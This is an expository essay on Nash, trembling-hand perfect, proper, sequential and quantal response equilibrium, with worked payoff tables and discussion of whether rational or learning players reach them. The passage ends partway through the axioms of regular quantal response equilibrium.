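# Nash, trembling-hand and quantal response equilibrium as models of rational play, and whether learning can rule them out

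## What is a Nash equilibrium, and in what sense is it rational to play one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own, such as firms setting prices, bidders at an auction, or drivers meeting on a narrow road. Much of the field tries to work out what rational players would do, and the best-known answer is the Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. It is a list of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by switching alone. Two later concepts modify it. The economist Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium keeps only Nash equilibria that still make sense when players have a small chance of making mistakes. In Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but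 don't always choose the best.

All three concepts describe a state in which players' choices and expectations are consistent with each other, but not how players reach that state. Game theorists have therefore studied which equilibria people reach by learning from repeated play. They have found that some learning rules (methods for choosing the next move from past experience of the game) never lead to certain equilibria. How much this matters depends on why we expect rational players to be in equilibrium.

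### Strategies, payoffs and best responses

A small game fits in a table. One player, Row, picks a row while the other, Column, picks a column, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. Each cell holds Row's payoff and then Column's. In Game 1, Row chooses between T and B, and Column between L and R:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A pure strategy is a single action, such as T. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, such as 0.7 to T and 0.3 to B. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent a player's preferences, including preferences over gambles. A player therefore ranks uncertain prospects by expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If Column plays L with probability q, Row's expected payoff is 1 from T and q from B. Playing T with probability p gives Row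 an expected payoff of p + (1 − p)q.

A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff given the other players' strategies. When q is below 1, Row's only best response is T. When q equals 1, T, B and every mixture of them give Row the same expected payoff.

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. In Game 1, L strictly dominates R because Column always gets 1 from L and 0 from R. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. T weakly dominates B because they earn the same against L and T earns more against R.

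Now for the central definition. Write σᵢ for player i's strategy, σ₋ᵢ for everybody else's, and uᵢ for player i's expected payoff. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

Each strategy is then a best response to the others. If the inequality is strict (> in place of ≥) for every player and every alternative strategy, the equilibrium is called strict, and any player who deviates alone does worse.

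A candidate equilibrium can be checked by comparing the payoffs of each player's pure strategies, given what the others play. A mixture's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of the pure strategies it uses, so the mixture is a best response exactly when each of those pure strategies is one. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives this as an equivalent condition for equilibrium. A player who randomises in equilibrium must therefore be indifferent among the pure strategies in the mixture, so a mixed equilibrium can never be strict.

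Whatever Row plays in Game 1, Column's only best response is L. Against L, Row gets 1 from T, B or any mixture of the two. There are therefore infinitely many Nash equilibria, in which Column plays L and Row plays any mixture of T and B, including either one alone. Both players get 1 in all of them. None of these equilibria is strict, since Row can always switch without lowering its payoff.

Column never plays R in any of these equilibria because R is strictly dominated. Nash observed that no equilibrium can involve a strictly dominated strategy, since its user would gain by switching to the strategy that dominates it. An equilibrium can, however, include a weakly dominated strategy. Row may play B with certainty, because (B, L) meets the definition just as (T, L) does. Many people find this odd, since B never does better for Row than T and can do worse. One of Nash's own examples from 1951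 has an equilibrium in which both players use weakly dominated strategies, and he labelled it an instance of instability. Perfect equilibrium is an attempt to exclude such cases.

### Why every finite game has one

Nash's existence theorem states that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium. The theorem holds only if players can use mixed strategies. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. For any pair of pure actions, one player would have done better by switching. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

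Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved the existence theorem in about a page, using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. His second proof, in the 1951 paper, needs only Brouwer's better-known theorem, by which a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex region into itself leaves some point unmoved. Take any list of mixed strategies, one for each player. For each pure strategy of each player, compute how much more it would earn than the player's current mixture, counting zero if it would earn less. Add that gain to the strategy's probability, then rescale so that each player's probabilities sum to one. The new list of mixed strategies varies continuously with the old one, so by Brouwer's theorem some list maps to itself.

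That list must be an equilibrium. At least one of the pure strategies a player uses earns no more than the player's average, so its gain is zero. If any of that player's other strategies had a positive gain, the rescaling would shrink the first one's probability and change the list. The rescaling leaves the list unchanged, so every gain is zero and no player can profit by switching.

The map looks a bit like a learning process, with players shifting weight towards strategies that would have given them a higher payoff. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the map has a fixed point, but not that applying the map repeatedly will lead to one.

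### Deduction by players who know the game

The mathematical fact that an equilibrium exists does not by itself give anyone a reason to play it. Nash offered two reasons near the end of his 1950 doctoral thesis. In opening the Nobel seminar printed as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, Harold Kuhn noted that these reasons appear in none of Nash's other publications.

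The first concerns a game that people play once, knowing its full structure. Nash argued that a rational prediction of their behaviour should be unique, that the players should be able to deduce and use it, and that knowing it should not give any player a reason to act against it. Only an equilibrium meets the last requirement. If the prediction were anything else, at least one player would deduce it, see a better reply, and falsify it by playing that reply. Eric van Damme said at the seminar that a theory of rational behaviour that prescribed any other behaviour would destroy itself.

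But the argument shows only that if there is a unique rational prediction, which all the players can deduce, then it is a Nash equilibrium. It doesn't show that there is such a prediction. Nash himself called this a "rationalistic and idealizing interpretation".

Without assuming uniqueness, we can start with rationality alone. A player is rational if they maximise expected payoff given their beliefs. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In separate papers in 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce showed that if only the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, each player will choose a rationalizable strategy, which is a weaker requirement than equilibrium.

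The rationalizable strategies are those that survive repeated elimination. The first round keeps every strategy that is a best response to some belief about what the other player might do. Each later round keeps those that are a best response to some belief confined to the other player's surviving strategies, until no more can be eliminated. In two-player games, this removes the same strategies as repeatedly deleting strictly dominated ones. Each later round also requires one more level of knowledge, first that the other player is rational, then that the other player knows I am rational, and so on.

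In Game 1, pruning removes only R, since no belief makes it a best response. T and B both stay because they are best responses to L. Every remaining combination is a Nash equilibrium, so in this game common knowledge of rationality alone leads to equilibrium, though it does not distinguish T from B.

Other games are less obliging. Hu and Kaneko (2026), in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, give this one, with the strategies relabelled here:

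| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5, 5 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| **b** | −2, −2 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **c** | −2, −2 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The only equilibrium in pure strategies is (a, x), where both players earn 5, but all six strategies are rationalizable. Row can sensibly play b if Row expects y, Column can sensibly play y if Column expects c, Row can sensibly play c if Row expects z, and Column can sensibly play z if Column expects b. The reasoning then repeats. So Row may play b and Column y, with both of them rational and both sure of each other's rationality to any depth. Row's expectation is then correct, but Column expected to win 1 against c and instead loses 1.

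Both players were rational here, but Column had a false belief about Row, which common knowledge of rationality does not rule out. Something else has to align the players' beliefs for them to reach a Nash equilibrium.

### What has to be added

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) identifies what players must know for their choices to form a Nash equilibrium. It starts with an almost self-evident case, in which every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose. Their choices then form a Nash equilibrium, even if they don't know what the other players know.

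Knowing the other side's choice is a strong assumption, and in a game like Matching Pennies it would defeat the purpose of being unpredictable. So for their main results Aumann and Brandenburger use a different interpretation of mixed strategies, which goes back to work by John Harsanyi in 1973. Each player picks a definite action without randomising, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about it. Aumann and Brandenburger call these probabilities a conjecture. This also removes an awkwardness in the usual interpretation, where a player who is indifferent among several actions must still randomise in exactly the right proportions.

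Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) proved that two players' conjectures, meaning the probabilities each assigns to the other's actions, form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture. Suppose Column thinks Row might take a certain action. Column knows Row's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that Row is rational, so this action must be a best response to Row's conjecture. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. Each conjecture therefore gives weight only to best responses to the other, which is the condition for equilibrium.

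In the three-by-three game above, Column would not have made this mistake if Column had known that Row expected y. Column would then have known that Row was about to play b, and would not have expected c.

The result requires only mutual knowledge, meaning that each player knows the facts in question. Game theorists had widely assumed that equilibrium required common knowledge, where each player also knows that the others know these facts, knows that the others know that, and so on without end. Aumann and Brandenburger quote several writers who held this view, including themselves in two earlier papers, and say they no longer think it right.

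With three or more players, the players' rationality and payoffs must still be mutually known, but their conjectures must now be common knowledge. The players must also share a common prior, meaning that any differences in their probabilities come only from differences in information.

An example in the paper shows what goes wrong otherwise. Rowena and Colin play Matching Pennies. A third player, Matt, can take a safe action that pays 2, or a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. If the coins are independent and fair, the bet is worth 1.5 on average, so Matt plays safe in the game's only equilibrium. But Aumann and Brandenburger construct a situation in which Matt's private information leads him to think a match is three times as likely as a mismatch. The bet is then worth 2.25, and he takes it. Everyone agrees that each coin on its own is fifty-fifty. The players have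 a common prior, their rationality is common knowledge, and all three know one another's conjectures. The conjectures still do not form a Nash equilibrium, because Matt believes the coins are correlated, and Nash equilibrium requires the players' choices to be independent.

Short summaries often misstate when players can deduce a Nash equilibrium. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, an online essay, gives the example of rational players with common priors, and common knowledge of both. The Matt example meets these conditions and shows that they are not enough. Aumann showed in 1987 that they yield correlated equilibrium, a broader concept that allows the players' choices to be linked.

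Hu and Kaneko dispute the view that Nash equilibrium is rationalizability plus an extra assumption, and argue that rationalizability is the less secure of the two. A rationalizable strategy must be best against *some* prediction of what the other player will do, and they object that the player arrives at that prediction arbitrarily. They prefer to require that a player's choice be best against *all* the predictions that the same criterion allows for the other player. When a game's equilibria are interchangeable, so that players who aim at different equilibria still reach one, this criterion selects exactly the Nash equilibria. Game 1's equilibria are interchangeable, because Column plays L in every equilibrium and Row's choice does not matter.

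Many games fail this criterion. One of Nash's 1951 examples has two strict equilibria, paying (1, 2) and (2, 1). If Row aims for the first and Column for the second, Row loses 1 and Column loses 4. Hu and Kaneko grant that reasoning alone cannot settle such games and that something further, such as a social norm, is needed. Nash remarked only that "empirical tests" showed a tendency towards the first equilibrium, and gave no details. It is also hard to see why rationality would require the criterion. Column in the three-by-three game maximised expected payoff against a coherent belief, which is all that rationality ordinarily means.

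The deductive justification therefore depends on players knowing what others expect. Aumann and Brandenburger give one realistic example of how a player could know this, though they don't want to make too much of it. A woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and knows what they are, so she knows his conjecture about her. Her knowledge comes from data on past customers, not from reasoning about the game.

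### Mass action

Nash's second justification begins with that kind of record. He called it the "mass action" interpretation, and it was little known for decades because his thesis remained unpublished. Jörgen Weibull explained it at the Nobel seminar. Each position in the game has a large population, one of potential Rows and another of potential Columns, and one member of each is repeatedly drawn at random to play. The participants need not know the structure of the game or be able to reason in any complicated way. They only gather experience of how well the various actions do.

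Nash then assumed that each action occurs in each population with a stable average frequency. Each population's frequencies are mathematically a mixed strategy, even if no individual randomises. People who have learned which actions have the highest average payoff will use only those. Every action in use is then a best response to the frequencies in the other populations, so the frequencies form a Nash equilibrium.

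This makes equilibrium a claim about learning. Players don't need to know each other's conjectures, or even that the others are rational, but the claim now depends on how people adjust their behaviour. Nash assumed that the frequencies are stable, so he showed only that if a population of successful learners has settled, it has settled at an equilibrium. He didn't show whether they settle or, in a game like Game 1 with infinitely many equilibria, which equilibrium they reach.

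## What does trembling-hand perfection rule out?

A Nash equilibrium requires each player to do well against what the others actually do. It puts no condition on what they would do in situations that never arise, so some equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Selten pointed this out in 1965. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, illustrates it with a game similar to Selten's, which we can read as a story about a market. An entrant stays out or enters, and if it enters, the incumbent either fights a price war or accommodates:

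| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Enter** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

(Enter, Accommodate) and (Stay out, Fight) are both Nash equilibria. In the second, the entrant gets 1 by staying out and would get 0 by entering, since the incumbent would fight. The incumbent gets 3 whatever it plans to do, because the entrant stays out. But if the entrant did come in, the incumbent would get 1 from accommodating and 0 from fighting. A rational incumbent wouldn't fight, and an entrant who sees this will enter.

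Selten's first remedy was subgame perfect equilibrium. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. A subgame is a part of a game that is a complete game on its own and starts at a point every player can recognise when play gets there. The incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame, so subgame perfection rules out the threat to fight.

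This doesn't work if players have to move without knowing exactly what has happened. In a game adapted from van Damme, Row can stay out or come in by route A or route B. If Row comes in, Column chooses between L and R without knowing which route Row took:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Route A** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Route B** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column does better with L whichever route Row took, and if Column plays L, Row would take route A and get 3. Yet (Out, R) is also a Nash equilibrium, because Row can get at most 1 by coming in against R. Subgame perfection doesn't exclude it, because Column can't tell which of two points play has reached, so Column's decision doesn't start a subgame. Selten returned to the problem in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), where he conceded that it had been premature to call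 the earlier concept "perfect" and gave the name to a new one.

### The definition

The new idea was to give every situation some chance of arising. Players are assumed to sometimes do something they didn't intend, through what Selten called "momentary insanity". The entrant might then enter by accident, in which case an incumbent who planned to fight would do worse than one who planned to accommodate.

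A perturbed version of a game in table form requires players to give each of their pure strategies at least a small positive minimum probability. A list of strategies is an equilibrium of the perturbed game if only best responses get more than their minimum. A perfect equilibrium of the original game is a limit of such equilibria as all the minimums shrink to zero. Every finite game has a perfect equilibrium. A fixed-point argument like Nash's shows that each perturbed game has an equilibrium, and because probabilities lie in a closed and bounded set, some sequence of these equilibria converges as the minimums shrink.

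An equivalent definition does without the perturbed games. A strategy is fully mixed if it gives every action a positive probability. The strategies σ form a perfect equilibrium if some sequence of fully mixed strategies σ¹, σ², … converges to σ and, for every player i, every step k and every alternative σ′ᵢ,

uᵢ(σᵢ, σᵏ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σᵏ₋ᵢ).

Each player's strategy must be a best response to the others' error-prone play at every step of the sequence, not just to the error-free play in the limit. The strategy is still a best response in the limit, so every perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

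The simplest example is this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(Bottom, Right) is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 0. But if every action must be played with probability at least ε, Column sometimes plays Left, so Top earns Row at least ε while Bottom earns nothing. Row therefore plays Bottom as rarely as possible, and Column does the same with Right. In the only equilibrium of this perturbed game, Row plays Top and Column plays Left, each with probability 1 − ε, which approaches (Top, Left) as ε shrinks to 0. The same happens if the four minimums differ, so (Bottom, Right) is not trembling-hand perfect.

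### Weak dominance

Top weakly dominates Bottom in this game, and Accommodate weakly dominates Fight in the market game. No perfect equilibrium of a game in table form can include a weakly dominated strategy. When the other players use fully mixed strategies, every combination of their actions has some chance of occurring, including one where the dominated strategy does worse. It then has a strictly lower expected payoff than the strategy that dominates it, so it can't be a best response at any step of the sequence.

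With two players the converse also holds, so any Nash equilibrium in which neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy is perfect. If Row's strategy isn't weakly dominated, then by a theorem about separating convex sets it is a best response to some fully mixed strategy τ of Column's. In equilibrium it is also a best response to Column's strategy σ. Row's expected payoff is linear in Column's probabilities, so Row's strategy is also a best response to any blend of the two. Blends with weight 1 − 1/k on σ and 1/k on τ are fully mixed and approach σ as k grows. The same argument works for Column, and the two players' blends together form the sequence that the definition requires. (T, L) is the only perfect equilibrium of Game 1.

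With three players, a Nash equilibrium without dominated strategies need not be trembling-hand perfect. Suppose Row chooses between T and B, while each of the other two players has a strictly dominant action and plays it unless they slip. T gives Row a payoff of 1 unless both others slip, in which case it gives 0. B gives 1 if neither or both slip, and 0 if exactly one does. T doesn't dominate B, because B is better when both slip. So Row playing B while the others play their dominant actions is a Nash equilibrium without dominated strategies. But if the others slip independently, with small probabilities δ and η, B does better than T with probability δη and worse with probability roughly δ + η. No sequence of vanishing trembles makes B a best response, so the equilibrium isn't perfect.

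B would be defensible if the other two players tended to slip together. As van Damme explains, a strategy that isn't weakly dominated is always a best response to some fully mixed, possibly *correlated* play by the others, but Selten's trembles are independent. Linear programming can check perfection quickly in two-player games, but with three players the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

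### Where perfection makes a difference

For games given directly as a table of payoffs, perfection almost never excludes an equilibrium. Suppose Row plays a weakly dominated strategy in an equilibrium of a two-player game. The dominating strategy never does worse, and it can't do better against Column's equilibrium strategy or Row would switch. So both strategies must give Row exactly the same payoff against every action Column uses. If we drew the payoffs at random from a continuous range, the probability of this would be zero.

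The result holds for any number of players. Harsanyi proved in 1973 that in almost all games in table form, every equilibrium is regular, so it moves only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. Small trembles affect the players' incentives as a small change in payoffs would. The game with trembles therefore has an equilibrium close to each regular one, which makes the regular one perfect.

The exceptions matter because games with moves in sequence produce ties systematically. In the market game, the two cells in the top row are identical because in both the entrant stays out and the incumbent never acts. If we change what the players earn when the entrant stays out, both cells change equally and the tie remains. So perfection rules out almost nothing in simultaneous games with arbitrary payoffs, and matters mainly in the sequential games for which Selten designed it.

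### Myerson's example and proper equilibrium

If rational players never use a dominated strategy, adding one to a game shouldn't matter. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, showed that it does. He used a game that amounts to the simple one above with an extra action for each player:

| | Left | Right | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
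| **Extra** | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

Bottom weakly dominates Row's extra action, and Right weakly dominates Column's. Yet adding these actions makes (Bottom, Right) perfect, although no tremble could support it in the smaller game. Suppose Column intends to play Right and slips to Left and to the extra action with probability δ each. Top then earns Row δ − 9δ = −8δ, Bottom earns −7δ, and Row's extra action earns about −7, so Bottom is the best response. By symmetry, Right is Column's best response when Row trembles the same way.

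Van Damme shows that the same can happen with a strictly dominated strategy. Suppose we raise Column's payoff for playing R against route B from 0 to 2 in the game with two routes. Row still has no reason to take route B, since route A always gives Row a higher payoff. But if Column thinks Row is more likely to take route B than route A when entering by mistake, then R is Column's best response, and (Out, R) becomes perfect, though it is not perfect if we delete route B.

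Myerson repaired trembling-hand perfection by requiring players to make worse mistakes much less often than milder ones. For a small number ε, fully mixed strategies are ε-proper if, whenever action a earns a player less than action b, the player chooses a at most ε times as often as b. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper strategies as ε goes to zero. Myerson proved that every game has at least one proper equilibrium and that all proper equilibria are trembling-hand perfect.

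In the three-by-three game, this condition excludes (Bottom, Right), and only (Top, Left) is proper. If Row nearly always plays Bottom, Extra gives Column about 7 less than Right, while Left gives almost the same payoff as Right. Column must therefore choose Extra at most ε times as often as Left. But then Top gives Row a higher payoff than Bottom, so Row must play Bottom at most ε times as often as Top, which contradicts the assumption that Row nearly always plays Bottom.

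Proper equilibrium has a similar weakness, because whether an equilibrium is proper can depend on whether we list a mixture of existing actions as a separate action. In another of van Damme's examples, Row can take a sure 2, leaving Column with 0, or enter a game where the players need to coordinate on either Row's favourite outcome, paying (3, 1), or Column's, paying (1, 3). If they fail to coordinate, both get nothing. It is a proper equilibrium for Row to take the 2 because Row expects Column to play for Column's favourite. Suppose we now add an action that takes the 2 with probability 3/4 and otherwise enters and plays for Row's favourite. Row could already randomise in this way, but the new action strictly dominates entering and playing for Column's favourite. Properness therefore requires Row to choose the dominated action far less often than the new one, so if Row enters, Column should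 expect Row to be playing for (3, 1). Column then plays for (3, 1) too, Row does better by entering than by taking the 2, and the old equilibrium is no longer proper.

### Sequential equilibrium

David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a closely related concept, sequential equilibrium, in 1982. At every point where a player might have to move, they have explicit beliefs about what has happened so far, and their strategy must be optimal given those beliefs. At points that play never reaches, the beliefs come from a sequence of fully mixed strategies, or trembles, that converges to the equilibrium. A player's choice needs to be optimal only in the limit, whereas trembling-hand perfection requires it to be optimal along the sequence.

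In a simultaneous game this makes sequential equilibrium no stronger than Nash, so (Bottom, Right) is a sequential equilibrium. In sequential games, trembling-hand perfection and sequential equilibrium both exclude the incumbent's threat. Kreps and Wilson showed that for any given order of moves and information, the two concepts agree for almost all payoffs, and van Damme calls the difference marginal.

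### Is a rational player's hand allowed to tremble?

Selten treated complete rationality as a limiting case of incomplete rationality. At that limit nobody makes mistakes, so it isn't obvious why rational players should guard against them. In Game 1, Row's only reason to avoid B is that Column might play R, which a rational Column never does. Velez and Brown (2019), in *Empirical equilibrium*, cite a 1992 paper by Larry Samuelson as perhaps the most sceptical study of the rule against weakly dominated strategies. They report that Samuelson found that no assumptions about what players know and believe give the rule a solid foundation in all games.

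Caution can also be expensive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* discusses this example from Kreps:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 10, 1 | 2, 0 |

Top weakly dominates Bottom, so perfection excludes (Bottom, Left) and leaves only (Top, Right). Row's payoff falls from 10 to 5 because Column expects Row to be cautious and switches to Right. Against Left, Row would still get 10 by playing Top. If we raise Column's payoff at (Bottom, Left) from 1 to 11, both players prefer that equilibrium by a wide margin, and perfection still excludes it. Two people who could talk beforehand might well agree to play it, and I doubt many of us would call them irrational.

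The definition also doesn't restrict which mistakes are more likely, and an equilibrium needs to be robust to only one sequence of trembles. How much this matters depends on what a tremble represents. Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, works through a game in which two players take turns. Player 1 can stop immediately, giving both players 2. Otherwise, player 2 can stop, giving both 1. If player 2 continues, player 1 can either stop, giving both 0, or continue, giving both 3.

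Selten applied trembles separately to each decision in a sequential game, as if each player had a different agent for each move. Player 2 therefore learns nothing about player 1's last move from a slip at the first. Player 2 expects player 1 to choose well at the end and carries on, so player 1 carries on too and both get 3. Dilmé reads a tremble as a small chance that a player is irrational throughout and follows a fixed plan. If the most common irrational plan is to carry on at first and stop at the end, and rational players stop at once, then a player 1 who carries on is probably irrational, so player 2 should stop. A rational player 1 then does best to stop at once and take 2. Both outcomes are perfect under Dilmé's reading, but only the one where both get 3 is perfect under Selten's.

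Applying trembles move by move can also let weakly dominated strategies back in, as Blume and Meier (2019) point out in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, because players then guard against their own future slips as well as other people's. In van Damme's example, Row can secure a payoff of 1 with two moves of their own, or let Column decide, and Column would also choose an outcome that gives Row a payoff of 1. If Row thinks Column is less likely to slip, Row will let Column decide, even though that strategy is weakly dominated by keeping the decision.

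We could demand instead that an equilibrium survive every sequence of trembles, but some games have no such equilibrium. Suppose Row can take a sure 2 or enter a version of Matching Pennies that pays at most 1. Row never enters on purpose, and Column's best reply to an accidental entry depends on which action Row is more likely to play by mistake. This is one reason Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed in 1986 that a game's solution should be a set of equilibria rather than a single one.

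The best defence of trembles is that a rational plan should allow for error. Without them, it is hard to say what a player should think after a move that no rational player would make. If an entrant who was supposed to stay out enters, the incumbent can no longer assume that everyone is following the plan. With trembles, the incumbent can coherently explain the entry as a slip and choose the best reply. Selten and, later, Philip Reny both concluded that a theory of rational behaviour has to leave room for irrational behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the practical point that people have to learn the games they play. Even a rational player should therefore give some weight to the possibility that others have misunderstood the game, and may often play as if they believed in trembling hands.

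This defence is convincing for the market game and for (Bottom, Right), where every tremble leads to the same conclusion and the player loses nothing by taking the precaution. It is weaker in Myerson's game and Dilmé's, where the conclusion depends on which mistakes people make. A player who expects real mistakes needs to know how common they are and whether people make fewer of them when more is at stake. Perfect equilibrium specifies neither, because it allows any pattern of mistakes as long as they become vanishingly rare.

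## What does quantal response equilibrium assume about players?

In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players make mistakes at a definite rate, and they make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff. The mistakes never disappear, so each player also has to take account of everyone else's.

Quantal response equilibrium takes its model of choice from psychology. People asked which of two lights was brighter were nearly always right when the lights differed a lot, and did little better than chance when they hardly differed. Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959 built models of such choices, and economists later used similar ones for individual decisions such as how to travel to work. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied this approach to games, with expected payoffs in place of brightness. In a game, a player's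 expected payoffs also depend on how noisily the others choose.

### From errors to choice probabilities

Suppose a player's actions have expected payoffs π₁, π₂ and so on. The player perceives each payoff with an error and picks the action that looks best. The perceived payoff of action j is

πⱼ + εⱼ/λ,

where εⱼ is a random draw and λ, the precision, is a positive number. The larger λ is, the less the errors matter. With two actions, the player picks the first if ε₂ − ε₁ is less than λ(π₁ − π₂), so the probability of picking it rises smoothly with the payoff gap.

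The exact formula depends on how the errors are distributed. The usual choice is the extreme-value distribution, in which an independent draw for each action falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). If action j has drawn the error x, it looks better than action k when k's error is below x + λ(πⱼ − πₖ). Multiplying these probabilities over all the other actions, and then averaging over x, gives the logit formula:

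Pⱼ = exp(λπⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λπₖ).

At λ = 0 every action is equally likely. If one of two actions pays one unit more than the other, the player picks it 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 95% of the time at λ = 3. As λ grows without bound, the player almost always picks the best action. The probabilities depend only on payoff differences, so adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs does not change them. Multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as making λ ten times larger, so a value of λ means little until we know the payoff units.

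A logit player gives some probability even to a strictly dominated action. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating earns 4 or 5 less than defecting, depending on the other player's action. When both players have λ = 0.4, each cooperates about 16% of the time. At λ = 4, they almost never cooperate.

### Beliefs that match the noise

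In a QRE, every player chooses by such probabilities and correctly expects the others to do the same. If σ is a list of mixed strategies, π(σ) the expected payoffs it produces and P(π(σ)) the choice probabilities that follow from those payoffs, a QRE is a list σ* for which

σ* = P(π(σ*)).

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a quantal response equilibrium always exists. Their proof is simpler than Nash's. A tiny change in beliefs can switch a player's best response from one action to another, which is why Nash needed either Kakutani's theorem or a specially built map. Quantal responses change continuously, so P(π(σ)) is a continuous map from lists of mixed strategies to lists of mixed strategies, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that it has a fixed point.

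A QRE can be far from every Nash equilibrium, because players respond to each other's noise as well as adding their own. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a sum of money, and both receive the lower sum. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gets a bonus at the other's expense. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, so in the only Nash equilibrium both name the lowest sum allowed. But if the other player's claims are spread out and the bonus is small, a high claim risks little and may earn a lot. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that for some payoffs the logit QRE puts almost all its probability at the top of the range.

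### Asymmetric matching pennies and the own-payoff effect

In this version of Matching Pennies, Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch, but Row wins more by matching on Up and Left:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left one time in five. The logit QREs are as follows:

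| λ | Row plays Up | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.391 |
| 3 | 0.682 | 0.251 |
| 10 | 0.568 | 0.205 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.200 |

We can check the line for λ = 1. If Column plays Left with probability 0.391, Row earns 4 × 0.391 = 1.56 from Up and 0.61 from Down. With that gap of about 0.95, the logit formula gives Up a probability of 0.722. Column then earns 0.278 from Left and 0.722 from Right, and the formula gives Left a probability of 0.391, the value we started with.

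Column's probability moves steadily towards its Nash value as precision rises. Row's probability rises well above one half and then falls, so more precise players are not always closer to Nash equilibrium.

If the 4 were a 1, the game would be ordinary Matching Pennies, and both players would play each action half the time at every λ. If it were a 9, Row would play Up 89% of the time at λ = 1, and Column would play Left 31% of the time. In Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time in all three games. Row's mixture has to keep Column indifferent, and Column's payoffs are the same in each game, so only Column's mixture changes. Many people find it strange that raising Row's payoff from an action doesn't change how often Row takes it.

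In a QRE, changing Row's own payoffs does affect how often Row plays Up. If Row still played Up half the time, Column would be indifferent and would play Left half the time. Up would then earn Row 2 on average and Down only 0.5, so Row would play Up more often than Down. Game theorists call this the own-payoff effect.

Jack Ochs's original experiment with this game also shows why payoff units matter. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) converts its payoffs to 1982 US cents, which makes one unit worth about 0.28 cents to Row and 1.11 to Column. At λ = 1.5, the QRE then has Row playing Up 61% of the time and Column playing Left 41% of the time. With the payoffs in the table above, the figures at the same λ would be 73% and 33%.

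### Structural and regular QRE

Goeree and colleagues use the name structural QRE for the version in which errors are added to payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey's general definition requires each error to average zero and different players' errors to be independent, but it lets the distribution of a player's errors differ from action to action. This makes the definition too permissive. Suppose a player chooses between payoffs of 1 and 2 and always perceives the 2 correctly. The error on the 1 is +2 with probability p and −2p/(1 − p) otherwise, so it averages zero. The player picks the worse option with probability p, and p can be 0.99. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that with this much freedom QRE can fit any behaviour.

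Less contrived assumptions can also produce odd results. Suppose three options pay 1, 2 and 3, with independent, normally distributed errors, and the error on the worst option varies far more than the others. The worst option will then look best quite often, while the middle one almost never will.

Goeree and colleagues' 2005 paper therefore starts from the choice probabilities themselves. A player's quantal response function, which turns a list of expected payoffs π into probabilities Pⱼ(π), is regular if it satisfies four axioms:

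- Interiority: every action has some chance of being played, so Pⱼ(π) > 0.
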